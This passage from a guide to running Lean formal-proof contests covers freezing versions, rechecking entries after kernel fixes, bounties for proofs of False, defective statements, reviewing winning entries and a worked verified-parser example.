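An organiser can copy this practice by asking reviewers for a concrete input or a wrong entry that the judge accepts, instead of a general opinion on the statement. The reviewers should also differ more than Philipp's, which were nearly all the same model run in separate sessions. Philipp acknowledges that such reviewers can share blind spots and suggests using a second model family.

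### Fixed versions and patches

Keeping the software and tests fixed while a contest is open keeps the scores comparable. The Lean Kernel Arena runs in rounds for this reason. The checkers, tests and version of Lean may all change between rounds, so Lean advises comparing results only within a round and archives the old results.

But an organiser who never updates leaves every known bug unfixed. The Lean (2026) release notes warned that the kernel bug behind the Collatz "disproof" worked even against Comparator, so anyone who read them could have attacked a judge still running the old version. Other fixes can wait, such as the one six days earlier for a bug that did not affect Comparator, according to Lean (2026).

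The organiser can get most of both benefits by freezing the task and updating the checkers. Entrants keep the same version of Lean, the same library and the same challenge file for the whole round. A newer kernel can recheck the text that Comparator exported, as long as the export format has not changed. A workable rule would be:

1. The organiser stores the exported text of every accepted entry.
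2. If a newly reported bug could get an entry past the judge, the organiser stops all payments, updates the checkers, runs the planted entries again and rechecks every accepted entry.
3. If the bug clearly cannot get past the judge, the update waits until the end of the round, when only the prize-winning entries need a recheck.
4. If an accepted entry fails a recheck, a person finds out why before removing it. The entrant may resubmit after a timeout or an unsupported feature, but not after an invalid step.

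The recheck is practical because 500 entries take about 13 hours on one machine, assuming 96 seconds per entry, the median time for Comparator on AXLE's requests.

Payments have to stop as soon as someone reports a bug, and the organiser should follow Lean's own announcements rather than the public catalogue of security flaws. Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug on 28 July 2026, but the catalogue entry, VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), appeared only on 20 August. An organiser who relied on the catalogue would have left the judge open to attack for 23 days after the fix.

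### Paying for proofs of False

A proof of `False` solves every challenge in the contest, which gives whoever finds one a strong reason to keep it secret and claim the prizes. An early bounty site for the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, ran into this problem. Hirai (2017), in *Blockchains*, describes how the site, Proof Market, offered 0.999 bitcoin for a proof of `False`. In January 2014 somebody submitted this:

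```
Inductive False := I.
Theorem inhabitant : False.
Proof. exact I. Qed.
```

The entry's top line defines a new type, also called `False`, that has an element `I`. The rest of the entry proves this new `False` rather than Coq's. Hirai paid the bounty and called it "well deserved". The site banned certain words, but the entry used none of them, and nobody had compared its `False` with the original.

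Hirai later closed the site because "anything was provable". In *Is there a bounty system?* (Khoriaty, 2024), a discussion on Lean's forum, Kevin Buzzard recalls that each new proof of `False` led to immediate claims on all the bounties. Hirai concluded, "I trust bounties more than proof checkers", which makes sense because the bounty exposed a flaw that the checker could not.

Bounties for proofs can also work well. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), Adams describes how Thomas Hales offered cash for each of about 700 lemmas in Flyspeck, the project that formalised a proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. Contributors could use any method that added no axioms and proved the agreed statement under the agreed name. Hales assigned lemmas on request and reran every submission, and about ten contributors succeeded. An anonymous contest with one large prize is a very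 different setting.

A contest should pay for proofs of `False` from a separate fund. HOL Zero, a small proof assistant built to check proofs from other systems, is a precedent. In *HOL Zero*, Adams offers $100 for any problem related to soundness. In a mailing-list thread with Schmalz, Adams says the project's website lists every such vulnerability, including those Adams found.

For a contest with large prizes, a $100 reward for reporting a bug is probably too little. Suppose the prizes total $10,000 and a fraudulent proof has a 5% chance of surviving the final review. Submitting that proof is worth $500 on average, five times the reward for reporting the bug. A $1,000 reward would make reporting the bug more profitable than exploiting it, and so would a strict enough review. The calculation leaves out reputation, which matters little to an anonymous entrant.

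The fund should pay the first person to report each bug privately, with a file that reproduces it. The report should also identify the faulty program. When Fomin (2024) presented a bounty system for Lean in *blockchain theorem bounties*, Kim Morrison suggested a bounty for proving `False` to expose flaws in the system's checker, but warned that people would mistake a bug in that checker for a bug in Lean. With the Proof Market entry, the site's comparison failed, while Coq correctly accepted a proof about a different `False`.

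In the same discussion, Mario Carneiro predicted that people would empty any such fund several times and advised against putting much money in it. Bolton Bailey proposed holding all payments for about a week, so that a group of trustees could block them if they learned of a proof of `False`. The delay helps only if people examine the winning entry during that week, so the organiser should publish it at the start.

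### When the statement is wrong

If the organiser publishes the wrong statement and an entrant proves it as published, refusing to pay would punish the entrant for doing what the contest asked, but paying the full prize would reward people for looking for misprints instead of solving the problem. In the discussion that Khoriaty started, Jireh Loreaux points out that an organiser may have both legitimate and illegitimate reasons to withhold a bounty, so such a market needs arbitrators.

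A compromise is to reserve the main prize for the intended problem and pay a smaller, fixed reward to the first person who exposes a defect. This reward would cover a trivial proof of a statement that is too weak, a refutation of one that is false, or a clear report of the defect without a proof. An arbitrator with no stake in the prize money decides whether a statement is defective by comparing it with the informal problem the organiser published at the start. The organiser then posts a corrected statement as a new challenge. An entrant whose proof also works for the corrected statement gets the main prize, and the entry keeps its original submission date.

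Some contests already reward people for finding such faults. In Paradigm's *Spec Hunt Challenge*, entrants look for programs in the blockchain language Solidity that behave differently on the real system than a formal description in Lean says they should. Each confirmed difference earns a point and leads to a correction. In SAIR's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, entrants decide whether one algebraic law implies another and must submit either a Lean proof or a finite counterexample. A mistyped law would not block an honest entrant, who could refute the implication, but the organiser would still have to notice that the entrant had answered the wrong question.

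On a leaderboard, the fairest solution is to remove the defective problem from everyone's score for the round. The organiser can decide separately what to announce about the mathematics. Mickus and Petkevičius give each result two scores from 0 to 4, one for how complete the machine-checked proof is and one for how much credit the result deserves after a comparison with the source. A proof of a special case can get at most 2 for credit, and a proof of a weakened statement gets 0. This is a good rule for press releases, but it would be too harsh for deciding payment when the organiser caused the mistake.

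### Reviewing a winning entry

Adams recommends that reviewers assume malicious intent instead of arguing that an innocent mistake is unlikely. Adams printed a page of Flyspeck code that had been secretly altered to make HOL Light accept a false theorem, and challenged readers to work out how. The final Flyspeck proof has about 500,000 lines, so a reviewer who relied on reading it all would probably miss such a trick.

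The reviewer therefore starts by comparing the organiser's statement and its definitions with the informal problem once more. The reviewer should not rely on how the entry displays its own theorem. In one of Adams's examples, HOL Light displays a theorem that some number x is equal to every number y. The theorem is really about a single variable named "!y. y", which looks like the notation for "for every y".

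The next step is to rebuild the entry from its source files in a sandbox on a clean machine. This can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. According to the Xena Project, he declined to make any claim about the code until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. The rules should therefore state the largest machine the reviewer will use.

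The reviewer then runs Comparator with the latest versions of several kernels and reads the list of axioms. If the entry consists of parts checked in separate sessions, somebody also has to confirm that they use the same definitions, because correct parts can combine into an invalid proof if a symbol means different things in them. Flyspeck, for example, combined results from about 600 sessions of HOL Light with the output of a program generated in Isabelle.

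Some conditions need a separate check. For example, if the answer must be an explicit number, an entrant might define it as "the smallest n with the required property". The Zulip Chat Archive records that a user on Lean's forum asked for a way to add such a condition to Comparator, and that its developer, Henrik Böving, refused. He expected people to write careless conditions and then blame Lean.

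For a large prize, the reviewer can also turn each declaration in the exported proof back into source code and compile it again, as *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug* suggests. This would have exposed the Collatz "disproof", because Lean's front end rejects the faulty type that the kernel accepted. The idea comes from Thomas's side of a $256 bet with Max, his co-author on the post. Max expects that within a year a flawed AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users. Thomas expects them to catch it sooner, because a trick that fools the kernel usually looks strange when examined in another way. *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug* also warns that a small exploit is much harder to find in a very large proof. A week's delay before payment seems reasonable for a short entry, but a proof with millions of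 lines needs longer.

If the entry passes, the organiser announces the formal theorem and the versions of the software that checked it. If it fails because of a missing file or some other trivial fault, Adams advises repairing it if that is easy, since the question is whether a proof exists. In a race between entrants, the organiser should limit such repairs to changes that don't affect the mathematics.

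### A verified-parser contest

Suppose an organiser offers a prize for a verified parser in Lean. The file format is simple. A file is a series of records, and each record consists of one byte that gives its length, followed by that many bytes of content. The organiser supplies `encode`, which turns a list of records into a file, and asks entrants for the reverse:

```
def encode : List (List UInt8) → List UInt8
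  | [] => []
  | r :: rs => UInt8.ofNat r.length :: (r ++ encode rs)

def parse (b : List UInt8) : Option (List (List UInt8)) := sorry

theorem parse_correct (b : List UInt8) (rs : List (List UInt8)) :
    parse b = some rs ↔ encode rs = b := sorry
```

The theorem requires `parse` to return the records `rs` exactly when they encode to the file `b`, and to report an error (`none`) when no records do. No program can satisfy this theorem, although it looks right. A byte holds only 0 to 255, so `UInt8.ofNat` turns a length of 256 into 0. A single record of 256 zeros and a list of 257 empty records therefore both encode to a file of 257 zeros, and the theorem requires `parse` to return both lists for that file.

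The organiser discovers this while trying to prove the theorem for a simple reference parser. Replacing the right-hand side with `(∀ r ∈ rs, r.length < 256) ∧ encode rs = b` solves the problem. A weaker repair, requiring only that `parse` recover any valid list from its encoding, would place no condition on damaged files, such as one that lists a length of 5 and then ends after one byte. An attacker would choose such files, like the one that crashed lean-zip's archive reader.

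With the statement repaired, the organiser prepares for the other threats:

| Threat | Safeguard | Test before opening | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement allows a wrong parser | A second person formalises the format independently | Parsers that always report an error, drop the last record or accept cut-off records must violate it | Both people misread the format |
| The statement is impossible | Reward for refutations | Prove it for a reference parser | A later correction brings the fault back |
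| The entry adds an axiom or changes `encode` | Comparator, with three permitted axioms | Planted entries for each trick | A fault in Comparator |
| A kernel accepts a false proof | Several kernels, rechecks after fixes, reward for proofs of `False` | The Arena's invalid proofs | One file that fools every kernel |
| The running program differs from the proved one | Reject `implemented_by` and similar features | A planted entry with unproved code attached | Bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime |
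| The parser is too slow or cannot run | Time and memory limits on large files | A planted parser that tries every possible list | Slow inputs that nobody tried |
| The entry tampers with the judge | Sandbox, with the scoreboard on another machine | A planted entry that tries to overwrite both | A flaw in the sandbox |

Suppose that three weeks later, Lean's developers fix a kernel bug that also affects Comparator. The organiser stops payments and rechecks the 40 accepted entries, which takes about an hour. One entry fails because the updated kernel rejects a step in its proof, so the organiser removes it. A second runs out of time, and its author gets a chance to shorten the proof.

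The fastest remaining parser passes every check. During the week before payment, somebody finds a real file that the parser and an older program read differently. The file has a zero byte after the last record. Under the published formal statement, this byte is another, empty record, so the parser returns one record too many. The older program was written for files that always end with a zero byte, so it treats the byte as the end of the file. The parser satisfies the formal statement, but the statement describes the format wrongly. Under the contest's rules, the person who found the file gets the reward for the defect. The arbitrator must then decide whether the published informal description mentioned the final zero. If it did not, the formal statement matched the problem as published, and the entrant gets the main prize.
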